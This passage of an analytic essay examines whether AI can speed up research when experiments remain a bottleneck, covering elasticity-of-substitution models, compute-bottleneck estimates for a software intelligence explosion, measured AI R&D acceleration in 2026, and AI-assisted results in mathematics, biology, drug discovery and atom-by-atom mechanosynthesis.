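Suppose a is 0.5, experiments stay at today's level, and thinking grows without limit. If p is negative, the term containing C shrinks toward zero, and output approaches (1 − a)^(1/p). An elasticity of 0.5 means p = −1, so research can never go more than twice as fast as today. At an elasticity of 0.8, p is −0.25 and the limit is 16 times today's pace. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × E, which has no limit, but making research ten times faster requires a hundred times as much thinking.

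| Thinking compared with today | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

The column for 0.5 matches the simple speed-up formula, because with p = −1 and E = 1 the output is 1/((1 − a) + a/C), where a is the share of time spent thinking and C is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If better thinking also makes each experiment as useful as r of today's, E rises to r, which gives the version of the formula that includes r.

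The limit also depends heavily on a, the share of the work that is thinking. At an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is about 4 if that share is 30%, and 10,000 if it is 90%. Research could continue without experiments only if the elasticity were above 1, and even Yudkowsky does not claim that experiments are unnecessary.

### The task that is hardest to improve

Real research involves many more than two tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which people or machines carry out many tasks to make goods and find new ideas. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, growth eventually depends on the essential task that is hardest to improve, however good machines become at the others. They drew on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend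 to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, has become so much more productive that further improvements now add little to total output.

The same thing can happen inside a laboratory. Suppose research is half thinking and half laboratory work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Suppose also that thinking doubles in speed every year, while laboratory work gets 3% faster. Research speeds up by 36% in the first year. In the tenth year it speeds up by only about 3%, because almost all the remaining time is laboratory work. By then research is 2.7 times as fast as at the start, although thinking is a thousand times as fast.

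Aghion and his co-authors also worked out an exception to this argument. If machines can take over every task, growth can accelerate without limit. In the model, robots that run experiments therefore matter as much as software that designs them.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a later paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, develops the point by fitting a model of this kind to the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates in their forecast, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060. The forecast will be too low if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

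Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how well it does them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, an AI that does half the tasks infinitely fast doubles the pace of research, while one that does nine-tenths of the tasks only ten times faster raises it more than fivefold.

Anthropic reported that each of its programmers was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa used this figure in METR's *Notes* to estimate that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Writing code is only one of the researchers' tasks, and much of the extra code may be worth less than the code they wrote before.

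### Would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

AI research is the best-measured case, because its experiments run on computers and companies record how much computing power they use. Forecasters ask whether AI that improves its own software could keep accelerating progress without new chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power might soon stop such an explosion. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With a = 0.5, this gives a limit of about 6 times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which gives limits of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. It argues that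 the elasticity for AI research is probably higher than most of these estimates.

One reason is that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Within that range, different elasticities predict almost the same output. Doubling the amount of thinking raises output 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.39 times at 0.8 and 1.41 times at 1. A small error in the data could therefore change the predicted limit on output from 2 times to infinity. This is a strong objection to using the factory figures, but it doesn't show that the elasticity for AI research is high.

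The factory estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI progress would be if a company's staff were all as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Their median guess was six times as fast, but eight guesses are weak evidence for such a large effect.

Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this happens because people need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that doubles its workforce can't use the extra workers well until someone redesigns the production line. Forethought thinks AI researchers working at high speed might work out equivalent changes in days or weeks. That is plausible for software, because adopting a new method doesn't require constructing a building.

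Forethought argues that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself. If an AI program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of it, so E grows without new hardware. Sceptics can reply that only tests nearly as large as the biggest training runs are useful. Forethought answers that over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so such tests became rarer, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that small tests can often replace large ones. Chemistry has no close equivalent, because a better molecular tool doesn't speed up the microscope that tests it.

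Forethought also finds a limit below 10 implausible, after asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. But the two sides disagree about this very limit, so Forethought is choosing one set of guesses over another. A better argument is that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better training data or better software around a finished model, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the shortage.

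Its conclusion is that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1, which would allow a maximum pace of at least 32 times today's. It treats differences within this range as unimportant early on. However, with a thousand times as much thinking, the formula gives a pace of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, and defines one as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. (Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.)

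Some waiting would remain even then. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, so researchers could complete only four rounds a year, although smaller improvements to a finished model take less time. Putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Forethought estimates that doubling the thinking that goes into AI software doubles the software's efficiency about 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates by itself only if this figure is above 1, so Forethought gives software about an even chance of doing so. Its estimate for chip factories, the slowest of these processes to start, is higher, at about 80%, because robots that build factories can also build more robots.

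### Small tests and large models

How far small experiments can replace large ones is partly a factual question. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) investigated it for pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. They took one public training method and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. They found that better data had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

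Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ in a very large training run. An automated researcher could do a great many experiments of that size, and could look for good text by trying one selection after another. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

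Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how estimates of what thinking achieves can be distorted when new methods work better in larger training runs. In an invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient. This smaller figure is the relevant one if computing power stops growing. Davidson guesses that the real distortion is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

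### The acceleration of 2026

METR studied AI research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared in November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

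With an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.5, the formula allows at most a doubling, which would require unlimited thinking. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats the result as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra researchers barely help unless computing power also grows faster. He adds that the result doesn't test the more moderate view he finds plausible, that computing power will limit the pace to several times today's.

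It is hard to estimate p from such data because when C and E both double, the formula's output doubles whatever the value of p. Unequal growth helps only a little. With ten times the thinking and four times the experiments, output rises 5.7-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 6.2-fold at 0.8 and 6.3-fold at 1. No existing measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell these apart.

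Computing power has in fact grown quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. But a company also uses computing power to test ideas before it trains a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

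progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling the pace with more labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and research compute also doubles the pace, and nearly half of that gain comes from the compute. On this account, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the exact share is uncertain. The model also has an elasticity of exactly 1, so it has no limit by assumption and can't be used to look for one.

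The acceleration may have a different cause. In a comment from late 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. After pretraining, companies train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Anthropic may have made the same change later. If so, the doubling came from one good idea and the computing power to apply it.

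### Two companies' records of pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

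The date fits the idea that AI had begun to speed up the research, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that broke the trend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed a problem, then applied a backlog of human ideas using computing power that was already available. If so, the average over the whole record of about four years would be more informative than the slope since February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports part of this account, saying that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change may come from how OpenAI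 measured the loss, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Anthropic published its own record in December. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss barely changed, so loss is a poor measure of total progress.

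Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to his colleague Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. So larger training runs can't account for most of the improvement.

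Algorithms are a product of research, and researchers find good ones by testing ideas on computers, so better algorithms don't show that thinking was the main limit. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account is therefore compatible with a high elasticity, in which clever researchers need few tests, and with a low one, in which every better algorithm takes thousands of failed runs. Telling the two apart would require data from a period when a company's researchers became much more productive while their computing power for experiments stayed the same.

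### When research can't be divided

All these models assume that more researchers are always of some use. Trammell's model of July 2026 drops that assumption. The robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes is an example of what he has in mind, and Trammell turns it into a general limit. Let R be the total research effort available and P the most effort that existing tools and organisation can use at once. Then

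effective research = the smaller of R and P

This is the two-input formula with an elasticity of zero. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can find separate, useful work for only ten thousand, the other 990,000 contribute nothing until someone finds a better way to divide the work.

P has a limit for two reasons. First, many experiments consist of steps that must happen in order, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They can't escape these limits by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings.

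What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as R, the limit never matters, and the older models' predictions stand.
- If P grows more slowly than R but faster than technology itself, progress still accelerates without end, but later and more gradually.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

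Trammell thinks that P has usually kept up in the past, so a shortage of researchers mattered more. That record is weak evidence about AI, because the number of human researchers grew slowly, while a company could multiply its AI researchers within months. Copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training, which might raise P a great deal in one step, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

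His model limits only the gain from adding researchers. If each researcher becomes more intelligent and chooses better experiments, progress can speed up even when P is fixed. The model therefore counts most against forecasts that rely on huge numbers of copies, and much less against Yudkowsky's, which relies mainly on the quality of thinking.

Nobody has a good estimate of how fast P grows, and Trammell proposes an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same fixed period to work on it. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. They would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then see how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Fixing the period matters because improvements get harder to find as a project goes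 on, and in a long study researchers could mistake that for a failure to divide the work.

Whoever runs the experiment will have to decide whether to add computing power with each new agent. If they do, the results will measure how well research can be divided among agents. If total computing power stays fixed, the agents will also compete for test runs, and the results will begin to measure how far thinking can replace experiments.

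## 2026: AI in mathematics and in the laboratory

Trammell's experiment would increase the amount of thinking and hold everything else fixed. Something similar, though less controlled, happened in 2026, when machine reasoning improved sharply while most laboratory equipment stayed the same. If a shortage of reasoning was holding science back, the fields that need no physical experiments should have advanced first and furthest.

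Mathematics benefited from AI first, as both sides of the dispute would have predicted, because it involves almost no building, measuring or waiting. They disagree about how much laboratory science should gain, because they disagree about how many experiments better thinking can replace. The laboratory results therefore tell us more about the dispute than the mathematical ones, although they are much harder to count.

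### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 were solved each year. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were solved. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The recent annual rate is therefore 16 times the old record and about 70 times the old average.

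Counting only much-discussed problems helps avoid mistaking old solutions for new ones, because a solution to a problem that everyone in a field is watching is unlikely to go unnoticed or unchecked for years. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a longer list, a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some of the solutions were years old and had only just been found or checked.

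The ranking also relies on how often papers mention a problem, which is a poor guide to how hard it is. AI companies like to work on famous problems, so the top 100 may have sped up more than the rest of mathematics. The pace can't last, because the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written in August before most of the famous results, found an acceleration likely but hard to benchmark. The number of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that doesn't show how much they were worth.

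OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of what the results cost. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,000 to $11,000 with the failures included.

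Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general statement to be false. A computer can sometimes find these by searching through many candidates, without much insight. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. So fast searching for counterexamples doesn't explain the acceleration.

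### Two results about prime numbers

The most striking results concern the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2. Until 2026 mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrowed higher up the strip.

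One of the papers in OpenAI's release, 199 pages long, proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof clears a quarter of the strip. It follows that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about

x^(7/8)

For x = 10²⁴, that is 10²¹, or about 5% of the number of primes. The full Riemann hypothesis reduces the exponent to 1/2 and the error to about 10¹², or one part in 18 billion. (Both figures leave out factors that grow more slowly.)

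Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later, on 20 November, using the company's internal Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he announced the result in four pages and published a formal proof the same day. The proof is 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

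These results are very strong evidence that thinking was the limit in mathematics. If the simple formula applied, a 70-fold speed-up would mean thinking had made up at least 98.6% of the work, well above Duraisamy's guess of 90%. The calculation is crude because some of the gain came from working on thousands of problems at once rather than finishing each one sooner.

The October results are much weaker evidence about technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. Unlike a mathematician with a proof, an engineer with a correct calculation usually still has something to build.

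### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced the laboratory's first discovery on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The work began with a bottleneck in thinking. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of genetic sequences double every four years. Ordinary software sorts the sequences by features chosen beforehand, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to look for. A human expert might notice them, but can't look at billions of entries.

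Researchers set copies of Claude to examine reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. In some unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, Claude found the gene for one of these enzymes beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. CRISPR has a similar layout. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the search took 949 sessions and 21.5 hours without human intervention. People then directed further analysis and did all the laboratory work.

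In early October nobody knew what the system did. Yoon and colleagues found that infected bacteria make a lot of RNA from the repeated units, but they had not shown that the enzyme is active. To find out what the system does, biologists would normally have to disable parts of it in living viruses and see what changes.

Anthropic's claim to have been first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that the team had not published its research but had shared it with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. *Anthropic's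 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic's staff had guided the search more than the company suggested.

If Claude found the system independently, its agents needed less than a day for a step that had taken specialists years. But the Copenhagen team had a head start of up to four years and still hadn't published an account of the system. This suggests that noticing the system was a small part of the work, though researchers delay publication for many reasons.

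The history of CRISPR gives more support to the view that reasoning is the bottleneck. In 2005, three groups compared the DNA between CRISPR's repeats with known sequences and realised that some of it came from viruses, which suggested a defence system. An experiment confirmed this two years later. The decisive clue came from searching existing data, although earlier databases had contained too few virus sequences for the search to work. A similar clue to the new system's function might already be in a database, where Claude could find it quickly, but otherwise the answer has to come from the laboratory.

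### AI-designed drugs

Drug discovery has the longest record of AI-assisted laboratory work. The time saved in discovery is easy to confuse with the time trials take. A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for a first sign that the drug works, and Phase III tries to confirm this in hundreds or thousands of patients.

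Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that its drug rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico had a candidate in about 18 months and began Phase I within about 30 months of starting, roughly half the usual time. The trials then took nearly three years to produce a first sign of benefit. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Both groups had fewer than 20 people, so the drug still needed a much larger trial.

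Suppose a drug normally takes five years of discovery and seven years of trials. Halving the discovery time would shorten the whole project from 12 years to 9.5, making it 1.26 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.7 times as fast. But biology accounts for only part of the trial time. Each patient in the Phase II trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the rest went on getting approvals, finding patients and analysing results, and better organisation could shorten some of that.

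A larger gain would come from choosing drugs that fail less often. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished Phase I. Of these, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with the usual 40 to 65%. In Phase II, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. AI may therefore have helped chemists make safer molecules without improving their choice of biological targets. But with only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could be from about 12 to 74%.

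Earlier, much weaker AI produced all of these drugs. Drugs designed by the models of 2026 won't have Phase II results for several years, so we can't yet tell from clinical trials whether the models' better reasoning helps. R&D World noted that when Anthropic presented its search for drug candidates in June 2026, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who works on biology there, did not say what the company would do with promising candidates once they were ready for trials.

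### Six rounds in a robot laboratory

Robots can speed up the physical work directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 chose experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper, a technique that produces proteins in a mixture of cell contents, sugars and salts, without living cells. In six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best earlier method.

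By the earlier formula, T = N × τ, the number of rounds, N, matters more than the total number of mixtures tested. The laboratory tested about 6,000 mixtures per round, so it needed only six rounds. A person at a bench might test a few dozen at a time and would need far more rounds to test as many. This reduction in rounds comes from the robots. To measure what GPT-5's thinking added, someone would have to give the same robots and the same six rounds to a human expert, or to ordinary optimisation software, and compare the results.

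The task also suits automation unusually well. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much protein each mixture has made by how brightly it glows. Robots can dispense the liquid ingredients, and one mixture can start before another is finished. People still had to prepare the ingredients and look after the equipment.

### Other reasons mathematics moved first

Besides needing no physical experiments, mathematics is unusual because a program can check its results. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker either accepts it or points to the step that fails, and nobody has to read it. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete proof of this kind. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so even very capable models still made mistakes that someone had to find.

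Automatic checking also makes training data easy to produce. A model can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the ones that pass, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Epoch AI relies on automatic checking too, selecting unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can test a proposed answer even though nobody knows the right one. Because answers to such problems are easy to check, the results can't be used to judge how well AI does when checking is hard.

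AI has trouble with some biology tasks that need no experiments. Laura Luebbert, a computational biologist, argues that AI agents improved faster at programming than at biology because code can be checked with tests, while biology has few results that are both meaningful and easy to verify. Her team tested AI agents on 120 realistic requests to fetch virus sequences from a public database, scoring them against answers that people had checked by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% for the weakest agent to 91.3% for the best. One model, given the same request for Ebola sequences three times, returned 106, 15 and then 5 of the 266 it should have found.

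The team then wrote a program that carries out such requests reliably. With it, every agent scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. So part of biology's lag came from badly organised databases, which more thinking can fix without a laboratory. Luebbert expects that better models may soon manage without the program.

Software security resembles mathematics in both respects, because a researcher can often confirm a flaw by running the program. AI has helped people find many more flaws in 2026, and most of the extra reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, credit AI. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* also shows that the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew much more slowly. A count of findings can therefore overstate important progress, and the same may be true of a count of theorems.

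The amount of effort also differs. OpenAI gave its model thousands of mathematical problems at once, whereas Anthropic's biology laboratory had been open for only about half a year when it announced its first result. The table compares the cases.

| Task | Physical work | Automatic check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematical problems | None | Yes, with a formal proof | 32 of the top 100 in six months |
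| Software flaws | None | Often | Many more found, but far less growth in those used in attacks |
| Fetching virus sequences | None | Only against answers checked by hand | 17 to 91% accurate, and over 90% with a better tool |
| Cell-free protein mixtures | Done mostly by robots | Yes, by brightness | 40% cheaper after six rounds |
| Function of the new enzyme system | Considerable | No | Unknown in early October |
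| Effectiveness of AI-discovered drugs | Years of trials | No | 4 of 10 passed Phase II |

AI generally did best on tasks without physical work and on tasks with an automatic check, but the two groups overlap too much to tell which feature explains the results. Cell-free synthesis is the only task in the table that combines physical work with a quick automatic check. It went fairly well, which suggests that checking matters, but a 40% saving is a much smaller advance than those in mathematics.

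The eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues examined took six years on average, and 27% of that time was physical work. If AI made everything else instantaneous, such a project would still take about 1.6 years, so one that began in the middle of 2026 would finish in early 2028. There is a delay even for quicker work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a binding protein used to take months per target, and that making and testing the designs still takes weeks, whatever software is used. A lack of great laboratory discoveries by December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that AI can't speed them up.

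### Telling the explanations apart

The next few years should provide better evidence. The most useful fields to watch are those that, like mathematics, either need no new experiments or have answers that are easy to check, but not both. Explaining old climate records or reinterpreting stored telescope data takes no new experiments, but no program can certify the answer. Improving a catalyst takes physical work, but an instrument can measure the result within hours. If building and measuring are the main limit, work on existing climate and telescope data should speed up almost as much as mathematics did, while catalyst research stays near the ceiling in the simple formula. If checking is the main limit, catalyst research should speed up more as laboratories buy robots, and there should be many new explanations of the climate records but little agreement about which is right.

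A shortage of training data would instead make fields advance suddenly once someone had collected enough measurements, as protein prediction did, and the fields with the largest data sets would advance first. If a difference in effort explains the gap, it should shrink as companies spend more on biology and chemistry, even without faster instruments. Companies could test the effort explanation sooner by giving equal computing power to a set of mathematical problems and a set of biological problems that existing data can answer.

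To allow for the delay, researchers should group projects by the year they began instead of the year they published. If biomedical projects begun in 2027 with the best AI available typically reach a first working result in two years instead of six, the simple formula would be enough to explain the gain. If they take six months, thinking must have replaced much of the physical work, or robots must have sped it up. If they still take five years by the early 2030s, the delay will no longer explain why the gain is so small, and the people who expected experiments to set the pace will have been right about biomedicine.

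Counting the experiments behind each success would help show whether laboratories are replacing experiments with thinking or running them faster. Robots shorten each experiment but leave the number much the same or raise it, whereas better thinking should reduce the number, as it did for binding proteins. Few laboratories publish their failures, so they would need to keep and share complete records. These records would be especially useful for mechanosynthesis, where each attempt is slow but a microscope can show whether a carbon atom has landed in the right place.

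## 2025 and 2026: the first controlled placement of carbon atoms

In December 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published the first results from a new kind of STM that uses designed molecules as tools. By June 2026 the company had used these molecules to remove hydrogen, add carbon and remove silicon. Freitas and Merkle, who had spent the early 2000s calculating how such tools might behave, co-wrote all three papers on this work.

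### Turning the microscope upside down

An ordinary STM has a sharp metal tip. The last few atoms of the tip determine what the image looks like and how the tip reacts, but researchers usually don't know how those atoms are arranged. They often shape the tip by pushing it into a surface, which leaves a random cluster of atoms on the end, and the cluster can change during the experiment.

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues solved this by swapping the roles of probe and surface. Their probe is a blunt silicon crystal, and its flat end, tens of nanometres across, is the building site. The tools are molecules standing on a second silicon surface that faces the probe. Each molecule is a small cage, mostly of carbon, with three legs that bond to the surface and a germanium atom at the top. A pair of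 carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom that stops the pair reacting too early.

When the probe passes over an upright molecule, the current flows through the top of the molecule, which acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. Moving to another molecule is like changing tips, except that the new tip can image the same atoms immediately. The researchers know the molecule's structure because chemists made it, and they can see the atoms it is about to react with.

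To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the operator:

1. finds a molecule that gives a clear image and chooses a hydrogen atom;
2. raises the voltage to about 4 volts, which knocks off the iodine and leaves a reactive carbon atom at the top;
3. lines up the carbon with the chosen hydrogen and sets the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction;
4. brings the surfaces 0.2 nm closer, withdraws and takes another image, then goes 0.05 nm deeper each time until the image changes;
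5. moves the probe to an unused molecule and inspects the result.

At the larger of the two separations in the team's calculations, the hydrogen atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV. In a flask, heat would get it across, but the experiment ran at 4.4 kelvin, where that would practically never happen. Instead, the probe's movement brings the surfaces together, which shrinks the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower.

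The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In the other trial it broke, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. Of the 27 atoms, only 20 came from the intended place. Heat can't explain the misses, because at 4.4 kelvin even a soft tool with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre would typically stray by only 0.008 nm, and neighbouring hydrogen atoms are more than 0.2 nm apart. More likely, the scanner drifted, the tool leaned, or the gap left by the hydrogen atom hopped to a neighbouring silicon atom.

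### Adding carbon

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes the carbon experiments. The team started with a silicon probe covered in hydrogen, which makes it unreactive. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This exposed two reactive silicon atoms, the only nearby places for the carbon to bond.

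They then brought up a tool without its iodine cap. According to their simulation, the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon as the surfaces approach each other. When the surfaces separate, the bond between the inner carbon and the germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bridges the trough.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. By repeating it nine times with fresh tools, the team arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X. They could also add two more atoms to a carbon pair already in place by aiming a tool at it, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported on silicon before. In one sequence they placed two pairs side by side and extended both into chains. The success rates for the four steps were 93, 97, 92 and 84%, so the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time. The carbon pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks in the cold microscope.

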